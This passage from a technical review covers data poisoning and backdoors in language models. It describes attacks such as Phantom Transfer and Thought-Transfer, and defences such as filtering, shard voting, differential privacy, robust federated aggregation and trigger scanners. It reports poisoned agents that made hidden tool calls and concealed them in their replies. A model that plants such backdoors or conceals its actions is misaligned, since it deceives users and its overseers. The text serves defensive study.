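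In an example with five samples of two numbers each, the clean samples are (1, 3), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), and the poisoned one is (6, 2). The average is (2, 2), and subtracting it gives (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (4, 0). The squares of the first numbers add up to 20 and those of the second to 4, and the two numbers are uncorrelated, so v is (1, 0). Each clean sample scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 16.

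If the poisoned sample is instead at (2, 2), much closer to the others, the squares after centring add up to 0.8 for the first number and 4 for the second, so v becomes (0, 1). The clean samples still score 1, but the poisoned one scores 0, so the defender would delete it last. The method works only when the poison causes more variation than the ordinary differences between clean samples.

Outlier methods vary in how much poison they remove. The speech-classifier defence, which groups similar representations, removed over 98% of the poison in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for paired images and text that removed at least 90% of the poison from each of 19 datasets, while three earlier filters averaged 47%, 37% and 7%. But in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the poisoned examples were ordinary question-and-answer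 pairs on relevant subjects, and most configurations of three outlier detectors and a judge found none of them.

### Phantom Transfer

The most demanding test of filters so far is Phantom Transfer, which Draganov and colleagues released in February 2026 and have since revised. They started with the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. A teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, answered them as briefly as possible under a hidden instruction to love Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns associated with the target, or in which a judge, reading it three times, detected any favour towards the target. The remaining answers were as mundane as a three-word definition of an API.

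They fine-tuned four main student models on this data (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B) and asked each one 50 versions of a question such as which religion it liked best. Students trained on Gemma's poisoned answers named the target about 51% of the time, averaged over the 16 combinations of student and target, while those trained on ordinary short answers almost never did.

Draganov and colleagues count 11 data-level defences, one of which is a control that deletes samples at random. They ran six of them on all 16 combinations:

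| Defence | Average rate of naming the target |
|---|---|
| Deleting a random 10% (control) | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, compared with ordinary Alpaca answers | 51.6% |
| Word frequency, compared with a clean version of the same dataset | 52.8% |
| Judge with no knowledge of the attack | 53.3% |
| Judge told the target and the method | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 35.9% |

The rate was higher with the control than with no defence, so differences of a few points mean little. Paraphrasing helped most, but unevenly. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the rate for Reagan from 76% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 46% to 52%.

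The other five defences, tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini, did no better overall. Four of them, including spectral signatures, looked for outliers among representations and left the preferences at rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the clean data and all four kinds of poison, which no real defender would have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the others at 34% to 56%.

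These results are less conclusive than they look, because every sample in the main datasets was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of poisoned samples, which filtering could not reduce, so a filter could hardly have succeeded without deleting almost everything. Outlier methods had no clean samples to separate from the poisoned ones, and subtracting the average removes whatever all the samples have in common, including any shared sign of poisoning.

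The detection rates are stronger evidence. The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples for any target. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2% of them, but 7.8% of a clean dataset. If those rates held for a dataset that was 40% poisoned, filtering with the uninformed judge would raise the poisoned share to about 42%. Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored dataset of 50,000 samples, half of them clean. Models trained on it favoured Catholicism more when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither filtering with the informed judge nor paraphrasing reliably prevented this.

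The attack also has limits. When the researchers tried it with 30 public figures, the largest student model, with 27 billion weights, became at least 20 percentage points more likely to name the target for only eight of them. The attack produces very short answers, which would look odd in most datasets. Nobody formally tested whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned data, and training was too expensive to repeat for every combination. Mixing in clean data can weaken the effect if the developer has enough trusted data.

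### How harmless text can carry a preference

Phantom Transfer is a modified form of subliminal learning. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, subliminal learning caused a model trained on lists of numbers to answer in German. Individually harmless samples can together carry a signal. Suppose a pro-Britain bias makes a model choose one of two equally good words 52% of the time instead of 50%. An answer containing that word is only 1.04 times as likely to come from the biased model as from an unbiased one, so a judge can infer almost nothing from it. Over 10,000 such choices, the word should appear about 5,200 times instead of 5,000, while chance would typically account for a difference of only about 50.

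Training adds up the gradients from all the samples, but a judge that reads the samples one at a time doesn't assess their combined effect. Clarke and colleagues' results are another reason not to judge samples one at a time. A word-frequency test does measure totals, but a ratio of 1.04 is far too small to stand out from ordinary differences between two datasets.

The calculation doesn't explain why the student acquires that particular preference. A shared starting point doesn't explain it either, because Phantom Transfer, unlike earlier subliminal learning, works between different families of model. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, so a teacher's slight bias in wording has much the same associations for any student. As this would predict, open-ended prompts, which leave the teacher more choice of words,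 transferred the preference better. With 5,000 answers to such prompts, the student named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended prompts.

One result fits this explanation badly. The researchers produced answers by pushing a model's internal activity towards the preference, and did not remove the ones that expressed it openly. Students trained on these answers mostly named the target or a close relative of it less than 20% of the time. The researchers say they find this confusing, and they haven't identified which features of the text carry the preference.

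### Poison in one subject, effects in another

Inspecting every training example about privacy isn't enough to rule out biased privacy advice. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) took a dataset of 1,000 problems with step-by-step reasoning, none of them about online privacy, and altered the reasoning in ten chemistry problems so that it also promoted a particular privacy service. They left the questions and the correct final answers unchanged. After fine-tuning on this data, a model with 14 billion weights recommended the service in 69% of its answers to privacy questions, compared with none before.

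Teaching the model a false claim was harder. When the altered reasoning exaggerated how much anonymity such services provide, the error appeared in 22% of answers about privacy. Fine-tuning on the poisoned datasets still improved the model's scores in maths and science, so a developer judging the datasets by those scores would have wanted to keep them.

Unlike Phantom Transfer, this attack leaves visible evidence, because the chemistry reasoning mentions the service, and a person reading the ten examples would probably wonder why. But the reasoning in such datasets often runs to thousands of tokens per example, and automatic checks worked poorly. Chaudhari and colleagues first tried removing text with high perplexity, the measure of unpredictability that Souly and colleagues used. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than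 deleting at random.

They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each example for consistent reasoning. At a false positive rate of 14%, it caught 41% of the examples in which they had appended the foreign material, but only 18% of those in which a language model had blended it in. In a dataset of 1,000 with ten blended examples, this filter would remove about 139 clean examples and two poisoned ones. The judge did better when the foreign material came from a different subject, but blended examples within the same subject were very hard to tell from clean ones. The test used only 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples, so the exact rates are uncertain.

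### Agreement between independent sources

If a filter can't recognise the poison, a developer can look for effects that only some of the data produces. In July 2026, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, proposed a method for developers who buy or collect several datasets for the same task. The developer trains a separate teacher on each dataset, has the teachers jointly write new answers to all the prompts, and trains a fresh student on those answers. In the simplest version, the score of each possible next token v, given the text so far c, is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

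score(v | c) = min over i of p_i(v | c).

Suppose one teacher's data taught it to begin every answer with "Eagle" and another's with "Topaz". Each teacher gives its own prefix a probability of 0.95, the other's prefix 0.001 and a normal opening 0.049. Averaging the teachers would give each prefix about 0.48. Taking the lower of the two probabilities for each opening gives scores of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.049. Dividing these scores by their sum turns them back into probabilities and gives the normal opening 0.96.

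Narang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which both datasets also taught the model to end with a joke. The student kept the joke marker in 94.1% of 320 answers and never used either prefix. They also tested hidden preferences for pandas and eagles, passed on through lists of numbers. For this test they used a more cautious rule, which departs from the original model only where all the teachers changed in the same direction. This student kept the joke marker in 86.2% of answers, and its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the original model's. They have not tried the method on Phantom Transfer, which uses ordinary prose rather than number lists.

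Requiring unanimity can also remove useful behaviour. When one of the four datasets lacked the jokes, the teachers' joint answers contained none in 128 attempts. When support from any three teachers was enough, jokes appeared in 104 of 128. But in a separate experiment where three of the four teachers had learned bad medical advice, the three-teacher rule allowed that advice in 36 of 80 answers. Requiring unanimity kept it to between 2.5% and 5% of answers, both in that case and when fewer teachers had learned the bad advice.

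The method depends on provenance controls, meaning checks on who produced each dataset, because a single actor posing as three suppliers could fake the agreement the method relies on. The developer also has to know which examples came from whom, and more sources must teach the useful behaviour than share any one harmful effect. Narang and colleagues built their datasets to meet that last condition, and in the medical experiment the teachers in each group differed only in the random choices made during training. It remains untested whether datasets from real suppliers differ enough in their faults for the method to work.

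### Questioning the trained model

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining source checks and tests of whole datasets with audits after training. They audited models that had learned to favour Reagan, using a judge to decide whether anything seemed wrong. When the models were asked simple questions about their loyalties and favourite things, the judge flagged a problem in every evaluation, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned Gemma-3. It recognised less often that someone had steered the model's preferences, doing so in 60% of evaluations for one poisoned model and 30% or fewer for the others. Petri, an automated interviewer, gave the poisoned models scores close to the unpoisoned model's.

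Direct questions, which didn't contain the trigger, were much less useful for the backdoored models. They raised suspicion in 80% of evaluations of Gemma-3 but in only 20%, 10% and 0% of evaluations of the other three students, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. The judge never recognised a backdoor from the answers.

Even a successful audit of this kind doesn't identify the samples responsible. A developer with good source records could retrain the model without each supplier's data in turn and see when the preference disappears. That may be affordable for fine-tuning on a few datasets, but hardly for pretraining on a billion web pages.

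## Training methods that limit any one contributor's influence

Some training methods limit how much any one sample, record or machine can change the finished model, whether or not anyone suspects it. Unlike filters, these methods don't depend on detecting poisoned samples, and the hardest ones to detect in the previous section looked like ordinary text. For several of these methods, the developer can calculate the limit.

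### Separate models and a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split a training set into shards, trained a separate image classifier on each, and returned the label with the most votes. They assigned each sample to a shard by hashing its content, so adding or deleting one sample changes only one shard. The other classifiers stay exactly the same if the developer fixes the data order and random seed.

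The certificate assumes that a single change to a shard gives the adversary complete control of its vote. Let V₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and V₂ the number for the runner-up. With k changes the adversary controls at most k votes, and does most damage by moving them from the winner to the runner-up. The winner stays ahead if

V₁ − k > V₂ + k, which means V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Every other answer trails by more votes, so the condition covers those too. The developer only has to count votes to check it. Altering a sample counts as two changes because it may change the sample's hash, which would remove the sample from one shard and add it to another.

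Levine and Feizi certified at least half of their test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. A harder task needs more examples per shard, which leaves fewer shards to vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to answer correctly, no method can tolerate more than some constant times N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

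Splitting the training data is a problem for pretraining, because a good language model needs an enormous amount of text. Certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents, which were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, takes at least 501 shards whose models all give the same answer. If a corpus of 260 billion tokens is split into 501 shards, each has about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million weights, while the whole corpus would be enough for one with 13 billion.

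### Voting on tokens

Ghitu and Wicker apply the method to post-training, where every shard can start from the same pretrained model. Suppose 50 shards vote on the next token as follows:

| Token | Votes | Corrupted shards needed for a strict lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Already leads |
| B | 12 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 13 |
| D | 2 | 15 |

The lead of 18 votes certifies A against 8 changes, which require a lead of at least 2 · 8 + 1 = 17. This is a stability certificate, so it rules out any change to the token from up to 8 changes. Nine changes could produce a tie at 21 votes each, and the tie-breaking rule would decide the result.

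If only D would be harmful, the developer can use a validity certificate instead. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), finds the fewest corrupted shards that could make one chosen token win. It moves votes from the leader to the target until the leader is level with the next token, then lowers both together, and so on. In this example, 14 corrupted shards bring A and D level at 16 votes, and a fifteenth puts D ahead. The closed formula printed with the algorithm doesn't give 15 here on either natural reading of its symbols, so counting the votes directly is safer.

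The difference is larger when the models split their votes mainly between two harmless tokens. If the votes are 24, 22, 2 and 2, one change can produce a tie at the top, so stability can't be certified against even one corrupted shard. But to make one of the two-vote tokens win, an adversary has to take votes from both leaders, which again requires 15 corrupted shards.

### Sentences and conversations

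To protect later tokens as well, Ghitu and Wicker have all the models vote on each token before any of them continues. The winning token then becomes part of the text that every model reads. If k changes can't alter the first token, every model reads the same text before the second vote, so the second count is valid too. The same argument holds for each later token until one has too small a margin. A passage whose tokens tolerate 8, 11 and 5 changes therefore tolerates 5.

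To check a harmful phrase, the developer gives the models the beginning of the phrase and calculates how many changes would make the next harmful token win the vote. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest of these numbers, which is cautious because an adversary who wants the whole phrase has to win every vote.

Voting on each token is slow, so Ghitu and Wicker also let each model write several tokens alone, then have the models vote on whole phrases. With five-token phrases, this cuts the work of a validity check to about a fifth. However, "you should clean" and "you could clean" count as different answers, which can shrink the winning phrase's margin. In the paper's tests, later phrases often had stronger certificates than earlier ones because the models fell back on stock refusals. Ghitu and Wicker link this to the small amount of data in each shard, so a strong certificate can be a sign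 that a model has learned little.

Their certificate for several prompts or turns uses the fact that an adversary has to corrupt the same shards for all of them. Suppose three models answer three questions, and each question gets two safe votes and one harmful vote, with a different model giving the harmful vote each time. Corrupting one model can flip the answer to any single question, so no answer can be certified individually. But the corrupted model had already voted for the harmful answer to one of the questions, so the majority on that question stays safe and at most two of the three answers can fail together. For larger sets, Ghitu and Wicker find the worst choice of shards with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for optimising over yes-or-no decisions.

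This joint certificate doesn't identify which answers will survive. It also gives no extra protection against an adversary who cares about only one question.

### How much they could certify

The strongest certificates were for an agent that chooses which software tool to call. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion weights, on each. They treated any other valid tool call as harmful. For the median test prompt, an adversary would need to add or delete at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a harmful call. If the adversary replaces examples instead, the minimum is about half that.

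A figure so close to half the number of shards means that the models agreed almost unanimously, perhaps partly because 100 examples don't move a model far from its starting point. The certificate doesn't cover poison in OLMo's own pretraining data, which would reach all 500 models, and it doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. The ensemble chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare the ensemble with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

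The ensemble also takes much more computation to run than a single model. Running 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay, but would need enough hardware for 500 models at once. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median number of changes it could withstand to 163.

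The results for preference training were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker used DPO on 20 shards of HH-RLHF with three models of 1 to 4 billion weights, and measured how many tokens they could certify on average:

| Changed records | Stable tokens, ordinary vote | Stable tokens, run-off vote | Tokens before a given harmful reply could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8–6.3 | 8.0–8.3 | 20.5–25.4 |
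| 5 | 1.3–2.1 | 3.2–4.5 | 18.5–21.8 |
| 9 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.8–1.3 | 8.2–9.2 |

The run-off vote adds a second round between the two leading tokens. The headline figure of eight stable tokens applies only to a run-off vote with one changed record. With an ordinary vote, 20 shards can certify a token against at most nine changed records, even if all the shards agree. The last column covers one exact harmful reply, so it doesn't rule out a paraphrase.

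With nine changed records, TPA alone certified for 26–55% of prompts, depending on the model, that the first token of the harmful reply could not be chosen. The joint certificate, computed over batches of 100 prompts, raised this to 93–99%. Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than preference training, but their two experiments also differed in task and number of shards (500 versus 20), so the comparison is weak.

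Ghitu and Wicker also tested a backdoor attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models mention a chosen subject. Without shards, the attack succeeded 40% to 49% of the time in the worst cases. With 20 shards, it succeeded less than 6% of the time in every case. The certificate can't explain the drop, because at 10% the poison would reach every shard. The rate more likely fell because each model received only a twentieth of the poisoned samples and took 250 training steps instead of 5,000. The models must also have learned less from the honest data, and the check on ordinary behaviour only measured how often the models mentioned the subject without the trigger.

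### Triggers and live feedback

Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems their certificates do not solve, while *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting protects against them. Both can be true. If an operator counts the votes on a prompt that contains a trigger, the certificate is valid for that prompt, because models trained on clean shards have never learned what the trigger means. But certificates for test prompts without the trigger don't cover prompts that contain it. If the trigger phrase would change the answer of a model trained on clean data, the certificate guarantees only that poisoning doesn't change the answer further.

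The certificate also assumes that the honest data would have been the same without the poisoning, which can fail when a service keeps learning from its users. A poisoned shard may change an answer that had only a narrow margin. Honest users then rate the changed answer, and their ratings enter other shards, so one poisoned sample can affect several votes. Bose and colleagues' online certificates allow the adversary to react to each update, but only for much simpler models.

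### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular record was in its data. A training procedure T with this property gives nearly the same distribution of results with or without any one record. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P( T(D′) in S ) ≤ e^ε · P( T(D) in S ).

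In differentially private training, a smaller ε means a stricter limit on each example's influence. Developers usually enforce this limit by capping the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise to the sum of the gradients.

The same limit applies to poison. Let S be the event that the finished model recommends a dangerous drug combination. Changing k records one after another multiplies the bound by e^ε each time, so

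P( bad result with poison ) ≤ e^(kε) · P( bad result without it ).

If ε is 1 and clean training would produce the bad result once in a million runs, three changed records could raise the chance to at most about 1 in 50,000. With 13 records the bound is 44%, and with 14 it exceeds 100%. For 250 documents the factor is e²⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁰⁸, so the bound is above 100% unless the clean chance was below about 10⁻¹⁰⁸. Many practical versions of differential privacy also allow a small extra failure probability, which grows with the number of changed records too.

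Shortened gradients and noise may still weaken an attack even when the bound is too loose to be useful. But a useful bound requires a very small ε, for example about 0.009 to keep 250 documents from raising any probability more than tenfold. The limit applies equally to honest data, so 250 accurate pages about a rare disease couldn't teach the model much either.

Even a much looser setting can reduce what a model learns. In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on school maths problems. With ε at 8, its accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 7.9 points for five passes of ordinary fine-tuning. An ε of 8 still allows one record to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 3,000, and two records by up to almost 9 million.

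The guarantee improves if a "record" means everything that one contributor sends. If an adversary supplies 250 documents from one account, they then count as one change. This works for a hospital network with known members, but on the open web the adversary can publish under 250 names.

### Tuning by comparison

Labiad and colleagues' method fine-tunes a model with a search algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a small change to the model, and the system compares the changed model with the best one so far on the whole dataset. The only feedback the algorithm gets is which model did better. In the simplest version, 150 comparisons give it 150 bits of information about the data, which is less than 20 characters of ordinary text.

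A few poisoned records can matter only if they change the winner of a comparison. Labiad and colleagues bound the chance that this ever happens by

P( final model changes ) ≤ (2m + 1) · b / √(2πs).

Here s is the number of preference signals in each comparison, m is the number of those signals the adversary can alter in each comparison, and b is the number of comparisons. A preference signal could be one user's choice between two models or the result on one training problem.

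In the worst case, the two models are equally good and each signal is like a coin toss. Altering m signals can change the winner only if the honest count is within m of a tie, and at most 2m + 1 counts are that close. Multiplying 2m + 1 by the probability of the most likely count gives an upper bound on the probability that the winner changes in one comparison. Multiplying that bound by b gives a bound for all the comparisons together.

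The proof uses 1/√(2πs) for the probability of the most likely count, but the correct value is about twice that, so the safe bound is double the printed one. For 100 coin tosses, the formula gives 0.040 for the chance of exactly 50 heads, while the correct value is 0.080.

Labiad and colleagues' main experiments used 7,473 maths problems and, in many runs, 150 comparisons. If the adversary alters one signal each time, the printed bound is

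3 · 150 / √(2π · 7,473) ≈ 2.08,

and the corrected one is about 4.15. No probability can exceed 1, so neither guarantees anything. With a million signals per comparison the corrected bound would be 0.36, which is still a large risk from an adversary who controls one signal in a million. Real comparisons are often less close than coin tosses, so the method may be safer than the bound suggests. Labiad and colleagues tested whether outsiders could work out which records were in the training data, but they did not test a poisoning attack.

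The limited flow of information probably offers some protection that the bound doesn't measure, because an adversary has little room to teach the model a specific trigger and response through a series of wins and losses. The same limit applies to what the model can learn from honest data. In the experiment that compared this method with differential privacy, accuracy rose by 2.0 points with 300 comparisons and by 3.9 with 1,200. Each comparison also requires running the model on the whole dataset, which took 25 to 40 seconds on 16 powerful graphics processors.

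### Gradients from other people's machines

In federated and decentralised training, participants keep their data and send only gradients or updated weights. Nobody else can inspect the data, and a dishonest participant, which engineers call Byzantine, can send any numbers it likes.

The usual way to combine updates is to average them. Suppose four honest machines send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one weight, and a fifth sends −50. The mean is −9.16, so the weight moves far in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0, and it stays between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the fifth machine sends, whereas the mean can take any value. As long as fewer than half of the machines are dishonest, the median for each weight stays within the range of the honest values.

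Taking the median of the machines' updates suppresses contributions from a minority, whether honest or dishonest. If only two of nine machines hold any text in Welsh, the other seven will send values near zero for weights that matter mainly for Welsh, and the median will be near zero as well. The median would also suppress a backdoor trigger that appears in only one machine's data. Honest values may also vary widely because the participants have different data, and an adversary can then stay within their range while pushing in the same direction every time.

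Recent work on language models has therefore tried more selective ways to combine updates. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a network that compares groups of updates with one another and with earlier versions of the model, and gives less weight to inconsistent updates. They report accuracy 1.21% higher than existing defences, using Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models. They tested the method on sorting news articles and questions by topic, so the results give little information about backdoors in free text. They also provide no certificate for the learned weights.

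Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* that plain averaging can spread one participant's backdoor to the others. They connected 16 nodes without a central server. Each node trained a small set of added weights on its own data, exchanged them with its neighbours and averaged what it received. One node planted a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests containing a trigger. The honest nodes never trained on a poisoned sample, but the worst affected reached an attack success rate of 78%, compared with a refusal rate of 5% without an attacker. The rate hardly rose for the first twelve rounds, so an early check could have missed the attack.

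The CHORUS defence tests how each received set of weights behaves. A receiver puts an example of a refusal into the prompt and measures how often the model copies it, because a model with a refusal backdoor copies refusals more readily. All the neighbours who received the same weights then vote on whether to reject them. A second test looks for refusals that the sender's model seems to have memorised. Each test alone missed 8–10% of the attacker's updates in the main setting, but together they missed none. On models with 7 and 8 billion weights, CHORUS cut the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, and rejected at most 4.7% of honest updates. A rival method that looked for unusual directions in the weights rejected more than a third of honest updates and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

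CHORUS is a detector, so it doesn't limit the influence of an update that passes its tests. It needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood. Its first test checks specifically for refusals, so detecting a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code would require different tests.

### When each machine holds only part of the model

Taking a median requires several machines to send comparable updates. Large models often don't fit on one machine, so developers split the layers between machines, and each machine passes its intermediate results to the next. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that methods for combining gradients don't protect these intermediate results, and that an error in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones.

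SENTINEL sends every message through a trusted checking machine, which keeps a running average of recent messages passing through that point and flags any machine whose messages differ too much from the average. Dolatabadi and colleagues used this method to train models with up to 4 billion weights on as many as 176 machines. Checking takes much less computation than repeating every calculation, which would use about half of the available computing power. But the method assumes that no one tampers with the checking machines, the first and last layers or the initial training period.

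Weak attacks may also escape detection. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that these attacks barely affect whether training converges. That is reassuring about sabotage but not about backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* reports that an adversary who held only a middle part of the model could plant a backdoor, and that adding the trigger then reduced the share of safe responses from 80% to 6%. The experiments described here did not test whether SENTINEL would catch that attack.

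The largest open training runs rely on incentives. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced Gauntlet, which pays participants according to how it scores their updates, and describes its use in training a model with 1.2 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely, and Gauntlet again paid them. The run shows that open participation can produce a competitive model, but the model may still contain backdoors, because an update that improves ordinary predictions can also introduce one.

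### Guarantees, costs and scale

The methods differ in what they guarantee and what they cost. The last column covers only the experiments described above, not the largest tests anyone has run:

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Language models in these experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shards and voting | A given answer can't change, or a given harmful output can't win, within k changes | Every shard's model must run for each response, and each learns from less data | 500 models with about 1 billion weights, or 20 with 4 billion |
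| Differential privacy | k changed records multiply any probability by at most e^(kε) | Less learning from honest data | Fine-tuning at 8 billion weights |
| Tuning by comparison | A bound on the chance that the final model changes, which was above 1 at the scale tested | A pass over the whole dataset for each comparison, with modest gains | 8 billion weights, without a poisoning attack |
| Median of updates | Each combined value stays within the honest range if most machines are honest | Loss of rare honest information | CHORUS, which is a detector and not a median: 8 billion weights on 16 nodes |

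For a company that fine-tunes a small model on data from many suppliers, voting is the most useful of these methods, because it can certify individual answers against a realistic number of changes to the training data. Removing a bad record later also takes less computation, because only the model trained on that record's shard has to be retrained. To save computing time, the company could use the full ensemble only for actions with serious consequences, such as payments, and a single model for everything else, but the single model's answers would have no certificate.

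All these guarantees depend on how many samples, signals or machines the adversary controls, and none of the methods limits that number. In an open training run, one person can take part under many names, as with ratings from coordinated accounts, so an honest majority of names is no evidence that most of the people are honest. Organisations that know one another can check who is taking part, so the same guarantees protect them much better.

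## Finding planted behaviour in a trained model and repairing it

The guarantees in the previous section hold only up to a fixed number of changed samples, and they don't help a company that downloads a finished model from a stranger, which has to look for planted behaviour in the model itself. Removing that behaviour requires different tests, as well as records kept since before the attack.

### Why capability tests miss a backdoor

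A benchmark score is an average, so it can be high even if the model fails completely on rare inputs. If none of the questions contains the trigger, the planted behaviour doesn't affect the score.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested their backdoored agents on 18 benchmarks. The agents with 8 billion weights averaged within 0.6 points of the original model, yet made the hidden tool call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Scores fell by about six points for the agents with 4 billion weights. The researchers attribute such losses to fine-tuning in general, since an agent fine-tuned on clean data scored much like the poisoned ones.

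Safety benchmarks give mixed evidence of planted behaviour. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the poisoned 8-billion-weight agent and its clean counterpart scored within 0.3 points of each other. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found shifts of up to 10 points on the same benchmark in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models. Backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests lowered the score, while those that make its tone negative raised it. They recommend watching for unusual scores, but they measured these shifts against a matched clean fine-tune, which the tester in their scenario doesn't have.

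### Watching what the model does

Direct questions rarely exposed the backdoors in Draganov and colleagues' audits. Similarly, Pallakonda and colleagues' agents never mentioned the hidden call in their replies at the most predictable sampling setting. The original model, given the same call and its result, mentioned it in over 90% of replies. The agents learned concealment from poisoned examples in which the reply didn't mention the call, although the researchers hadn't rewarded it.

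Sampling at a high temperature can lead a poisoned agent to make the call without the trigger. A model gives each possible token a score s and chooses it with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. Dividing by T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T, so odds of one in a million at T = 1 become one in a thousand at T = 2. At T = 2, the poisoned agents made the call on 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary prompts, while a clean agent never made it in 12,000 trials. At the lowest rate, about 145 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. But Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the call by searching for its exact text, which a real tester wouldn't know.

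A tester can sometimes find a backdoor without sampling at high temperature, because many backdoors leak into ordinary prompts when poisoned training examples outnumber clean ones. In one sweep of 161 training runs, 20 of the 27 backdoored agents trained on such a mix made the planted call on more than 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 5 of the 36 other backdoored agents. Training loss did not show how strong a backdoor was, since it was nearly identical in runs from the same setting whose backdoors ranged from weak to almost perfect.

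The check that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend needs no access to the model. A small classifier labels every tool call as safe, warning or critical before it runs, which takes about 4 milliseconds. Only critical calls go to a larger language model, which checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justified the call. This cascade caught every malicious call and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate ones. The classifier alone caught every malicious call too, but flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Sending warnings to the larger model as well raised the cascade's false positive rate to 4.45% and could not catch any more malicious calls. When a smaller language model replaced the larger one, the cascade missed two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged, so it detected fewer than the classifier alone.

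All the malicious calls were copies of one command. The classifier had not seen it in training, which is encouraging, but the perfect detection rate shows only that the cascade recognised this command in many conversations. The attacker also did not try to disguise the call as something the user might have wanted. The cascade would wrongly block about 17 of every 1,000 legitimate calls. The average delay of 520 milliseconds is probably too pessimistic, because the reported error rates imply that about a third of the test calls were malicious. With hardly any malicious calls, the judge would read about 16% of the traffic instead of 43%, and the delay would be closer to 200 milliseconds.

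### Reconstructing the trigger

A company that has the weights can search for the trigger before anyone uses the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, exploit the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples continuations with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
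2. It collects strings that recur in these continuations.
3. It puts each candidate string before a few ordinary questions and computes a score.
4. It flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers enough.

The score in the third step is an average over the questions of

γ·A + δ·H + ζ·B,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is how much attention the question's tokens pay to the candidate, H is how unpredictable the output is, and B is the log-probability of the answer the model normally gives. All three tend to fall when the candidate contains the trigger, because the model then largely ignores the question and switches to the planted behaviour.

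The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and five of six that produced insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. The search assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, but the last step used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so the testers knew the attack type by then. When the scanner missed a fixed-reply backdoor, the trigger either wasn't among the collected strings or didn't score in the top ten.

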